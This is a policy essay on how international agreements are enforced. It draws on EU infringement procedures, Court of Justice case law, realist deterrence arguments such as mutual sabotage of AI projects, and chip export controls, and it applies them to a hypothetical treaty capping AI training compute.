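Governments answered on time in most years, but the Commission took about six times as long as its limit allows to review their answers. Since August 2020 its staff have had to reconsider any dialogue that lasts more than nine months, but they prolonged 65 per cent of the new ones, by 10.9 months on average. The 2023 figure looks worse than it otherwise would because the Commission closed many old files that year.

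The Commission attributes the delays to complex cases, internal approval and translation. The auditors found no link between the number of dialogues a department handled and its speed, so heavy caseloads do not explain the delays. The transport department took an average of 10.7 months per dialogue to handle 913, while the digital department took 23 months per dialogue to handle 147. The backlog is still large. *EU Pilot* (European Commission, 2022) reports that 223 dialogues were closed in 2021 and 561 were still open at the end of the year, which is about two and a half years' work at that pace.

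Cheruvu and Fjelstul, in *Improving the efficiency of pretrial bargaining in disputes over noncompliance with international law*, treat the exchanges before a court case as a negotiation, and EU Pilot as a reform that improved the Commission's communication with the officials who apply the law. Better communication should help most where a government has misread a rule or lacks staff. The study found that EU Pilot shortened the first phase of bargaining by about 74 days. Countries joined at different times, so those inside the scheme can be compared with those outside it, but the first 15 volunteered and may have been more cooperative to begin with. The gain is also small compared with how long dialogues have since become.

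### Easy cases and the threat behind the dialogue

Careful selection of cases probably explains little of EU Pilot's record. An enforcement theorist would object that dialogue settles the breaches that governments never minded correcting, and that the Commission can pick promising cases now that it chooses which ones go to EU Pilot. But the success rate averaged 73 per cent from 2012 to 2016, when nearly every eligible case went through EU Pilot, and 75 per cent from 2018 to 2023, after the Commission began to choose, although some of the dialogues closed in the later years had begun under the old policy.

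The threat of a formal case is harder to discount, because the EU has never tried dialogue without it. The Commission told the auditors that dialogue is often the most effective route because it is less confrontational, and that the imminent risk of a court case with fines speeds up compliance. Both may be true, but the success rate of dialogue in the EU cannot show how well it would work under an agreement that has no court.

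The success rate also depends on the Commission's view of what counts as a satisfactory answer. Fjelstul and Carrubba (2018), in *The Politics of International Oversight*, point out that when a dispute ends before trial, outsiders can hardly tell whether the government complied or the Commission gave up. From more than 13,000 infringement cases, they conclude that deliberate breaches are more common in the EU than accidental ones. If they are right, Chayes and Chayes misjudge the typical breach, at least in Europe.

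Defenders of management can reply that settling the easy cases with little effort frees lawyers to deal with the governments that resist. But this works only if the Commission acts promptly when dialogue fails. In 2013 it opened a dialogue with France over the right of EU citizens and their families to live there. The dialogue ended in January 2015 with nothing changed, and the Commission waited until July 2019 to open a formal case. France changed its rules in 2021, more than eight years after the original complaint.

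### Management in an AI agreement

An AI agreement would first need agreed definitions. If states capped the compute in a training run, they would need to settle whether later training of the same model counts towards the cap, and how to treat a run split between several data centres. Otherwise each government would write its own rules, as the Pentagon did for its missile tests, and could break the cap in good faith. The definitions would also soon go out of date. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties that put technical matters in an annex, which the parties can change by vote without ratifying the whole text again. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, updates its safety rules by vote, and an AI agreement could revise its thresholds in the same way.

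Shared evaluators would help with both ambiguity and capacity. If a joint team ran the same tests on models from every country, governments would not have to trust each other's standards, which the Paris declaration in effect requires them to do. The team could also work for states that host large data centres but have no experts of their own. The United States and China need this help much less, although they too may find it hard to keep track of what their companies build and export.

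The team would need enough staff to work quickly. If it took 64 weeks to assess a government's explanation of a suspicious training run, the company could finish and release the model in the meantime. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring the company to pause the run until the team finishes its assessment. They could also choose rules that are easy to check, as they did with ballast tanks. For example, they could require data centres to install equipment that records how much compute each customer uses.

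Chayes and Chayes accept that every treaty will have some breaches, just as the police tolerate drivers slightly over the speed limit. They expect governments to be stricter about security, but note that the United States tolerated many alleged Soviet violations because none of them threatened the military balance. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise tolerate late reports and incomplete test results, but not a hidden training run that would be enough on its own to produce the model the agreement exists to prevent.

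## The case for national courts, firms and citizens as enforcers

Some lawyers and political scientists think that judges, companies and voters at home do more than foreign governments to make a government keep its international promises. A government that would ignore a protest from abroad usually obeys its own courts, because it needs them to uphold the rest of its laws. States are also reluctant to punish each other because doing so harms them too, whereas a company that sues to recover an unlawful tax gets its money back.

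### A customs bill and direct effect

A country's constitution determines whether its citizens can rely on an ordinary treaty in court. By contrast, the EU rule of direct effect lets people and firms rely on certain EU law before national courts. Mańko (2023) traces this rule to February 1963 and a dispute over a Dutch customs bill.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) concerned an 8 per cent duty that Dutch customs charged the company Van Gend en Loos on a chemical imported from West Germany. The company objected that the rate had been 3 per cent when the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, took effect in 1958. Article 12 of that treaty forbade member states to raise duties on trade with each other. The Dutch customs tribunal suspended the case and asked the Court of Justice whether a private company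 could rely on Article 12, a type of question from a national court known as a preliminary reference.

The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that Article 12 bound only states, and that the treaty already let the Commission or another member state sue. The Dutch government warned that ruling otherwise could make states less willing to cooperate. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, also thought the article imposed a duty only on states.

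The judges disagreed. They pointed out that the treaty's preamble refers to peoples as well as governments, and that states had agreed to let national courts send them questions about the treaty. Article 12 was also a flat prohibition, which a court could apply without a national law. If only the Commission could act, it might act too late to prevent the damage. The judges therefore counted on "the vigilance of individuals concerned to protect their rights" as a second form of supervision. They left the tribunal to decide whether the old rate had been 3 per cent, since the Dutch government maintained that it had been 10.

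### An electricity bill and primacy

Direct effect would achieve little if a parliament could cancel it by passing a new law. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised, and he refused to pay a bill from the new state supplier, ENEL. The bill was for 1,925 lire, about €22 in 2018 money (Arena 2018, *How European Law Became Supreme*). Costa argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty, and the small-claims judge referred the question to both the Italian Constitutional Court and the Court of Justice.

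*Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964) established primacy, the rule that EU law prevails over national law, including laws passed later. The judges reasoned that each state had accepted the treaty on the understanding that the others were bound too, so none could exempt itself afterwards.

The same judgment limited what individuals can enforce. Only two of the four articles that Costa relied on gave him rights that a court could protect. Article 102, which required states to consult the Commission before passing a law that might distort competition, gave individuals no rights. The Commission had to make sure that states met such obligations, but Costa could not go to court over Italy's failure to consult or over the Commission's failure to act.

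### Andrea Francovich's unpaid wages

Andrea Francovich worked for a company in Vicenza that paid him only now and then. A local court ordered it to pay him about 6 million lire, but the bailiff found nothing to seize. An EU directive of 1980 required Italy to set up a scheme by October 1983 to pay workers whose employers went bust. Italy still had not done so after the Commission won a judgment against it in 1989, when the Court could not yet fine a state.

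Francovich went back to the Vicenza court and claimed the money from the Italian state. The court asked the Court of Justice whether he could do so. A court in Bassano del Grappa sent the same questions in a case brought by Danila Bonifaci and 33 colleagues, whose bankrupt employer owed them more than 253 million lire.

In *Andrea Francovich and Danila Bonifaci and others v Italian Republic* (1991), the European Court of Justice ruled that the workers could not use the directive itself to make the state pay their wages. It was clear whom the directive protected and how much they should get at a minimum, but each state could decide who would fund the scheme. However, the judges held that a state must compensate people who lose money because it failed to transpose a directive, on three conditions:

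- The directive must be meant to give rights to individuals.
- The content of those rights must be clear from its text.
- The state's breach must have caused the loss.

The national courts had to apply these conditions under Italian rules on damages, which were not allowed to make compensation practically impossible to obtain. Ten weeks after the judgment, the Italian government adopted a decree transposing the directive. The prospect of many claims for damages may have influenced the government more than the 1989 judgment had, although officials could already have been working on the decree.

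The decree gave claimants one year to sue and guaranteed only their last three months' wages, as the European Court of Justice recorded in a later case. For past losses, the decree compensated only workers whose employers had gone through collective insolvency proceedings, in which a court divides a company's assets among its creditors. Italian law exempted some employers from these proceedings, including the one that owed Francovich his wages.

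The Vicenza judge doubted that this was lawful and sent a second reference in 1993. In *Andrea Francovich v Italian Republic* (1995), the European Court of Justice upheld Italy's reading, so the directive had never covered Francovich, whose name lawyers still use for state liability. The ruling came twelve years after Italy missed the deadline.

### Treaties without an EU court

Most treaties offer individuals nothing like this. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argues that human rights treaties can still work through people within each country. Governments seldom punish each other for torture or unfair trials because they have little stake in how other countries treat their prisoners, but those prisoners and their supporters have a reason to act. Ratification puts human rights on the national agenda and gives lawyers and campaigners a written commitment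 to cite. Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so. People in stable autocracies had little chance of success, and people in stable democracies already had most of the rights in question.

Neither the United States nor China belongs to the group where Simmons found the most effect. Chinese campaigners would have very little freedom to press their government to comply with an AI treaty. Americans might do better than her findings suggest, because they do not already have the protection such a treaty would offer. But domestic pressure can also work against an agreement. AI companies would be better organised than the general public, and those that expected to lose from a limit on training would lobby to weaken it.

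The lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that states obey rules they consider legitimate, even if nobody threatens them. He thought governments feel more bound by a rule that is clear, was made through accepted procedures and applies to everyone alike. This is hard to test because a government is more likely to call a rule fair when complying is easy, so its obedience may show only that the treaty requires little. Even so, other countries might see an AI limit negotiated by the United States and China alone as a way for the two to protect their lead.

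### What happens to complaints

Citizens and firms can also report a breach to the Commission without going to court. The Commission pursued a small share of the nearly 43,000 complaints it registered between 2012 and 2023, and rejected 7,107 as ineligible. According to the European Court of Auditors, complaints led to 2,360 EU Pilot dialogues and to 140 formal cases opened without a dialogue. Another 1,512 formal cases followed a dialogue, but the Commission had started many of those dialogues on its own initiative. Even if all 1,512 had begun with a complaint, the total number of formal cases would be less than 4 per cent of the number of complaints.

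That understates what complainants achieve. They prompted about a third of all EU Pilot dialogues, most of which end with the state complying. But the Commission now takes up far fewer complaints than it used to.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible complaints registered | 3,210 | 2,497 |
| Complaints pursued | 854 | 135 |
| Pursued, as a share of those registered | 26.6% | 5.4% |
| Average time to a formal case or closure | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
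| Share that took more than a year | 34% | 48% |

The Commission closed many old files in 2023, which added about half a year to that year's average. The number of cases pursued fell mostly because of policy. Under its 2017 priorities, the Commission does not usually take up one person's case unless there are signs of a general practice. Auditors also examined 13 cases closely and found that the Commission had told the complainant about every step in only two.

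### Why few people sue

The Commission often advises people to take individual disputes to a national authority or court. In *Putting the citizen at the centre of EU enforcement* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, Drake and Bosangit object that this advice assumes people know their rights, know where to take a claim, and have the money and stamina to pursue it. They report research on passengers whose flights were cancelled during the pandemic. Few knew their rights at first, and many thought a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. The passengers trusted the airlines and national authorities to sort things out. Young adults were the least likely to think they had suffered any harm, and older people were the least likely to complain, because they struggled with online services.

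National courts also differ in speed. In 2023 a civil or commercial dispute took an estimated 771 days to resolve in Greece and 120 in Lithuania. The law also limits what people can enforce, because they can rely on a directive against the state but not against a private company. If a government fails to transpose a directive on working conditions, a public employee can rely on it in court, but someone doing the same job for a private firm usually has to find another legal route.

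The system also depends on national judges who are willing to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice and follow its answers. Drake and Bosangit note that some constitutional courts now insist that national law sets the limits of EU law. A government can also attack the independence of its judges, as Poland's did, so private enforcement is weakest against the governments most determined to resist.

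### Who could sue over an AI agreement

A private claim needs an independent court, someone who can show harm, and a rule that gives that person a right. Some AI obligations would easily meet the last two conditions. If states agreed not to deny citizens public services because of AI scores of their behaviour, someone who lost a benefit because of a low score could identify the authority responsible and ask a judge to restore the payment. The rule would be a flat prohibition, like Article 12, and the loss would be easy to trace to the breach.

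A cap on the compute used in a training run would also be a flat prohibition, with a numerical limit. But nobody has yet suffered a loss when an illegal run begins. The run endangers everyone alike, and many courts will hear a claim only from someone with a particular stake in it. Compensation would also come too late if the finished model caused a disaster.

Rival companies would be the most promising claimants. A laboratory that kept to the cap could lose customers to one that exceeded it, and it would have the money and expertise to sue. Van Gend en Loos also went to court for a commercial reason. The laboratory would still need some evidence of its competitor's run, which only a few of the competitor's employees might have, and a right to rely on the cap in the courts of the country where the run took place. If a government had ordered the run, it would probably plead national security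 and withhold the evidence.

Duties to report incidents or consult other governments would give individuals even less to rely on in court. They resemble Article 102, which the Court did not let Costa invoke. Most of the concrete promises that governments made about frontier AI in 2026 are of this kind. Even the EU leaves enforcement of its AI rules mainly to public authorities. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) contrasts the EU's data protection law, which is built on individual rights, with its AI Act, a product safety law under which only the EU's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

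The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, also lack the EU's legal mechanisms for enforcement. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in American courts, so Congress may first have to pass a statute. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and it is hard to imagine one stopping a training run that the leadership wanted. An agreement could require each country to pass a law that lets competitors, campaign groups or employees sue over a breach. But a later government could have that law repealed, and without a rule like the primacy of EU law, the country's courts would have to accept the repeal.

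## The case that only power and fear of retaliation hold states

If neither American nor Chinese courts can make their leaders keep an AI agreement, the only remaining restraint is the threat of retaliation by other countries. Realists, who explain what states do by their power and their need for security, think that nothing else ever restrained great powers. They argue that states put their own survival first because no world government protects them, so a great power keeps an agreement only as long as it benefits from doing so. Treaties and courts, in their view, record a common interest that would exist without them.

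The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. The history of the ABM Treaty fits his argument. The Soviet Union gave up its Krasnoyarsk radar while it still needed the treaty to hold back American missile defences. In 2002 the United States, facing a much weaker Russia, left the treaty to build such defences. The treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, which the United States gave.

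Realists agree with the enforcement school that governments weigh gains against losses, but doubt that an agreement can add much to the losses a state faces for breaking it. A state strong enough to block or ignore a penalty will not count it as a loss.

Realists also have reason to doubt that the EU's experience carries over to AI. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that Western European states could cooperate so closely after 1945 because the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over the contest for security. France no longer had to worry that Germany would turn its economic gains into military power. Washington and Beijing have no stronger power above them to reassure them in that way. Realism explains the EU's routine cases less well. France changed its rules on the families of EU citizens in 2021, although no other government had threatened it.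 A realist can answer that France lost little by giving way.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country that built superintelligence and controlled it could dictate terms to everyone else, and that one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. In either case, the country's rivals would have good reason to wreck the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which either side would be destroyed if it attacked the other.

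Rivals would start with spying. They could then use insiders to tamper with training data, or hackers to degrade a training run unnoticed, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, they could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government could do little to defend itself. Nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

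Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the hacking abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they write. They do support agreements backed by that threat. A state that could sabotage a rival's project can demand inspections instead, and the rival may accept them to prevent an attack on data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest an understanding, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres, and inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was keeping to the limits.

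Sabotage would address the hardest case for the enforcement school, in which the first country to succeed keeps its gain for good and later retaliation is useless. Take the same yearly payoffs as before: *T* for breaking the agreement alone, *R* if both sides comply and *P* if neither does. Suppose that rivals have a probability *s* of disabling the project before it pays off, after which everyone ignores the limit. Breaking the agreement is then worth (1 − s)T + sP a year on average, and complying pays if

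s ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, an even chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter a violation when *T* is 5. When *T* is 21, sabotage must succeed nine times out of ten. If sabotage of the project were also followed by an embargo or a war that lowered *P* to −5, about seven times out of ten would be enough. The larger the prize, the more deterrence depends on harm beyond the loss of the project. The offender also relies on its own estimate of *s*, which may be too low if it trusts its security services.

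Another weakness is that a government may not be able to tell whether a rival has attacked it. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert attacks because they leave few traces. Training runs are so unpredictable that engineers may mistake sabotage for a bug. But a government that does not know it was attacked learns nothing from the attack, and one whose run fails by accident may blame a rival and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that both sides should make it common knowledge that they are ready to sabotage each other's projects. A government would then expect dangerous projects to fail, whether or not it could trace each failure. This would help deterrence but make false accusations more likely.

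The other danger is escalation. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence is a promising strategy, but if laboratories became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain. Katzke and Futerman point out that a government might risk a strike because it expected the fighting to stay limited. They cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly turned to military force. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and to build data centres far from cities. But better cyberattacks would give laboratories more reason to strengthen their defences, which could sooner leave missiles as the only threat.

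### The race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman also treat states as rational actors that put survival first, but they think the danger of war and of losing control of the technology could make formal enforcement largely unnecessary. Their argument depends on the race being a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The table shows a country's payoff for each combination of its own choice and its rival's. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's figures. The prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs from the first example of the enforcement model, with 0 for a country that holds back alone.

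| The country's choice | Trust dilemma: rival holds back | Trust dilemma: rival races | Prisoner's dilemma: rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If the rival races, the country should race too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Both countries would rather hold back together, but they may still race if either suspects that the other will.

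How much trust states need before holding back depends on the payoffs. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better once *p* exceeds 1/9. In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust is enough, because racing is always worth more. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep the peace. They agree with realists that no promise can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

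The threshold is low because a country that holds back alone is given a score of 0, only slightly worse than a race. Realists regard being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst things that can happen to a state. If the score is −20 instead, the country needs to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows how such a fear can start a race. In it, American officials believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if they do not. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. They would stop if inspections convinced them that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think such a project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, but concede that this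 could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less compute.

This argument assumes that leaders fear losing control of AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect some to risk human extinction rather than lose to a rival. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 suggests that both see some danger in accidents, although it sets no limits.

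### Withholding advanced chips

A less violent way to pressure a state is to refuse to sell it AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to enriched uranium, since both are essential and only a few suppliers can make them. On 7 October 2022, the United States announced broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which it revised a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, introduced licence requirements for them in 2023.

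In 2026 the United States loosened its controls and then tightened them. Until January it presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. It then began to judge some applications case by case, including those for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists conditions such as independent testing in the United States and safeguards against remote access. In July a senior official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

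On 16 November, the US government tightened its controls on AI chip exports with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training models in other countries' data centres. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters now also need licences to sell advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Press reports had described $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have ended up in China.

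There is little evidence that these controls have changed how China governs AI. They could hardly have done so, because they aim to slow Chinese laboratories down rather than to change policy. China cannot get chips under any of them by keeping to a limit on AI, so they do not show whether the threat of losing chips could enforce such a limit.

American restrictions have led to retaliation and bargaining. In August, China responded to a series of them by tightening export controls on drones and their components and taking measures against six American entities, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). China condemned the November rule as "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

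A week later, however, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the previous suspension lasted a year and the new one will last two months, while a ban on sales to American military users stays in force. China can therefore still threaten to restore the wider ban. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), thinks Beijing badly needs to stop further controls and should negotiate "night and day". Withholding chips may therefore bring a government to negotiate, although so far China has done so to get the controls lifted.

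A threat to withhold chips also works only against a country that buys them. Regular sales would give the United States more leverage over China, but they would help Chinese laboratories build the models that Washington fears.

The leverage will fade if China learns to make equally good chips, and each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Defenders of the controls can reply that an advantage of a few years is still worth using to negotiate an agreement. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the main purpose of chip controls is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, which cannot build their own chip industry. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they could likewise withhold chips from a smaller country that refused to join.

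The supplier must also be willing to lose sales. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report, citing sources, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held up restrictions that Trump had approved three times. If so, a single minister was able to practise forbearance on a matter his president had decided. Scripps News (2026), in *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny*, reports that the Senate planned to question Lutnick about the sales.

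Even a determined supplier would not be bound by the rules it imposed on others. The United States can cut off China's access to advanced chips, but no country can do the same to the United States. Brazil and Singapore now face licence requirements without having broken any AI agreement. In the EU, the Commission can take any member state to court, including the largest. Realists would reply that great powers restrain each other, since China can withhold minerals and either country could sabotage the other's data centres. But this does not help countries that have no such means of retaliation, and nobody could stop the two powers if they agreed to relax a limit that protected everyone.

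Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a technical way to bind both sides: each AI chip would carry a small processor that could prove what the chip had been used for or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They warn that if one bloc designed this processor alone, it could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other bloc's chips. They propose giving each chip two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if the processors' outputs disagree. The United States would then need China's cooperation to run its own data centres, and a realist would expect it to refuse this arrangement for as long as it makes the better chips.

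## Are states that break EU law unwilling or unable?

The enforcement school and the realists expect governments to break agreements by choice, while the management school expects them to do so because they lack money, staff or time. The EU is a good place to test these explanations because the same laws apply to rich and poor, large and small states. Some researchers have tracked how every member state implemented a few directives. Others have counted thousands of infringement cases and compared the states that appear most often with those that rarely do.

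### Six labour directives in fifteen states

For *Complying with Europe* (2005), Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib, Miriam Hartlapp and Simone Leiber studied six labour directives of the 1990s in the fifteen pre-2004 EU member states. The directives dealt with working time, parental leave, written information about employment terms, and protection for pregnant, young and part-time workers. The team held more than 180 interviews with officials, interest groups and labour inspectors to learn whether each state had passed the required law on time and whether it was applied in practice.

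Many political scientists expected a state to resist a directive that differed greatly from its existing law, and to get stuck if many parties or institutions could block a new one. Falkner, Hartlapp and Treib (2006), in *Worlds of compliance*, report that neither idea explained much of what happened in the 90 cases. Countries seemed to have habits instead, so the team sorted them into three "worlds of compliance":

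- **Law observance** (Denmark, Finland, Sweden): ministries usually transpose directives on time and correctly, even against domestic interests, and inspectors and courts apply the result.
- **Domestic politics** (Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom): governments transpose a directive if no important party or interest group objects. Once a law passes, officials generally apply it.
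- **Neglect** (France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal): ministries often do nothing until the Commission steps in. They may then act quickly, sometimes by copying the directive word for word.

In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2007), Falkner and Treib studied three directives on working time and equal treatment in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. They added a "world of dead letters", where politicians fight over a law, parliament passes it, and inspectors and courts then fail to apply it. They also moved Ireland and Italy into it from the world of neglect.

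A German government that gives in to a lobby is unwilling to comply, while a labour inspectorate with too few inspectors is unable to. The neglectful states fit neither description well. Nobody in the ministry has decided to break the law, and nothing prevents officials from drafting the required legislation, but they do not get round to it until the Commission sends a letter. These states need a reminder more than money or punishment.

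The categories work less well as predictions. *In search of the worlds of compliance* (Toshkov, 2007) compared them with data on how many directives each state had failed to transpose between 1998 and 2005. The three original groups came out in the expected order, but the differences were barely significant. Domestic politics mattered no more in the domestic politics group than in the others. Surveys did not show that people in the law-observing countries cared more about obeying rules, although they trusted each other more. Toshkov tested only whether states passed laws, so his results do not test the claim that some states pass laws but do not apply them.

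### Power, bureaucracy and public opinion

Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, used more than 6,300 recorded violations to test three explanations together: that states break the rules because they are powerful enough to get away with it, because their administrations are weak, or because they do not accept the rules as legitimate. Powerful states broke the rules most, and small states with efficient bureaucracies complied best. The United Kingdom had about as much political power as Italy but complied much better, which Börzel and colleagues attribute to its more efficient bureaucracy.

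Börzel (2021), in *Why Noncompliance*, extended the count to 13,367 cases from 1978 to 2017. She counted reasoned opinions, the Commission's final warnings, because the Commission keeps most of its first letters confidential. Among the fifteen older members from 1979 to 2012, each extra point on her scale of voting power in the Council, where governments vote on EU laws, went with about 7 per cent more warnings a year. Each extra point on her scale of bureaucratic quality went with about 4 per cent fewer. Wealth per head made no clear difference. France and Italy comply about as badly as Greece and Portugal, which are much poorer, because a government needs both money and officials who can get ministries, regions and agencies to act together.

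Powerful states receive more warnings from the Commission than weaker ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they frightened it out of pursuing them. Börzel concludes that they use their power to hold out once a case has begun. Italy, France and Germany often let a dispute go to the Court of Justice, while Denmark and Portugal tend to give in early. If the Commission does sometimes spare large states, they break EU law more often than the number of warnings suggests.

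Voting power also rises with population, and a larger country has more towns and firms where breaches can occur. Size may therefore explain part of the result, but it cannot explain missed transposition deadlines, which are the same for every state.

States whose citizens disliked the EU broke its laws less often, the opposite of what Thomas Franck's theory of legitimacy would suggest. Ten more points of public opposition are associated with about 18 per cent fewer warnings. Börzel explains this by politicisation, the extent to which the costs of a law cause political conflict at home. A minister from a Eurosceptic country can tell the other governments that voters will never accept a costly rule, and so get a milder one that is easier to obey. If the costs cause conflict only after the law has passed, opponents can block it in the national parliament, and the state then breaks the law.

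The 1985 directive on environmental impact assessment shows both effects. It requires authorities to study the likely damage from certain projects before approving them. The British government, which already ran such assessments voluntarily, got the list of projects shortened over more than forty meetings. Germany, whose law dealt with air, water and soil separately, won no comparable concession. Its parliament then transposed the directive incompletely and more than two years late. Germany made the required changes in 2001, after the Commission had taken it to Court twice.

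The table sets out how Börzel describes some of the states.

| State | Voting power | Quality of administration | Public opposition to the EU | Compliance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Low | High | High | Among the best |
| United Kingdom (until 2020) | High | High | High | Good |
| Germany | High | High | Low | Average |
| Austria | Low | High | High | Average |
| Belgium | Low | High | Low | Poor |
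| Greece | Low | Low | Low | Poor |
| Italy | High | Low | Low | Worst |

Power and administration alone correctly predict how well ten of the fifteen older member states comply with EU law. The other five, Germany, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, have worse records than these two factors predict. Public opinion accounts for four of these cases, but not for Austria, which is Eurosceptic and well run but has only an average record.

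The finding on public opinion is also the easiest to doubt. The Commission may be reluctant to act against Eurosceptic governments for fear of increasing hostility to the EU, and this would produce the same pattern even if those states complied no better than others. In 2007, Börzel asked the fifteen governments' legal experts in Brussels about such bias. Fourteen replied, and more than two-thirds of them saw no systematic bias. The states they named as the best and worst at complying matched those in the Commission's figures. But these experts work with the Commission's cases every day, so their impressions are not independent of its choices.

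### Small newcomers with weak administrations

Ten formerly communist countries joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, and most have complied with EU law better than the older members. Lithuania's record is about as good as Denmark's. Many observers had expected the new members to do badly because they had inefficient administrations and problems with corruption. *Larger and More Law Abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier 2016) finds that new members complied better than existing ones after three of the EU's four rounds of enlargement. The exception was the southern enlargement of the 1980s, which brought in Greece, Spain and Portugal.

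The eastern countries had to adopt the whole body of EU law before they could join, and the EU gave them money and expertise to do it. Their governments set up central offices to track each directive and rushed the laws through parliament, so even a weak administration could have one efficient unit for EU law. This is good evidence for the management school, although the candidates were also working for membership, the largest reward the EU can offer. Most of these states are too small to hold out through a long case. Poland, the largest, has moved towards the average.

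The new members' good record may partly reflect what the Commission looked for. It gave them a grace period before opening cases systematically, and laws passed in a hurry may not be applied. Some researchers call Bulgaria and Romania notorious laggards, although their infringement figures are close to Sweden's and Finland's. But Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, whose work Börzel describes, examined how states applied 24 directives in four policy areas. They found that social policy, the field from which Falkner and Treib took their examples, was the only area where new members passed laws without applying them more often than old members did.

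### Late laws, wrong laws and laws that nobody applies

More than half of the reasoned opinions concern directives that states transposed late or only in part. Research on why governments miss transposition deadlines, including Koenig and Luetgert (2009), has found that delays are more common where several parties share power. Other studies find that delays also increase with the number of ministries that have to agree. New directives cause more delay than amendments to old ones. Regulations, which need no transposition, make up 87 per cent of EU legislation, but states have breached fewer than 2 per cent of them, compared with more than 60 per cent of directives. Part of this gap arises because many regulations are narrow and technical, but having to pass a national law also gives opponents a chance to delay it.

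Late transposition has become rarer. On average, states had transposed 91 per cent of the directives in force in 1990 and 99.4 per cent by 2013. But a government that transposes on time may still not comply. A state that reports no transposing law automatically faces a case, so a government can gain time by reporting whatever law it already has. Börzel cites research showing that the faster states transposed a directive, the less complete and correct the transposition was.

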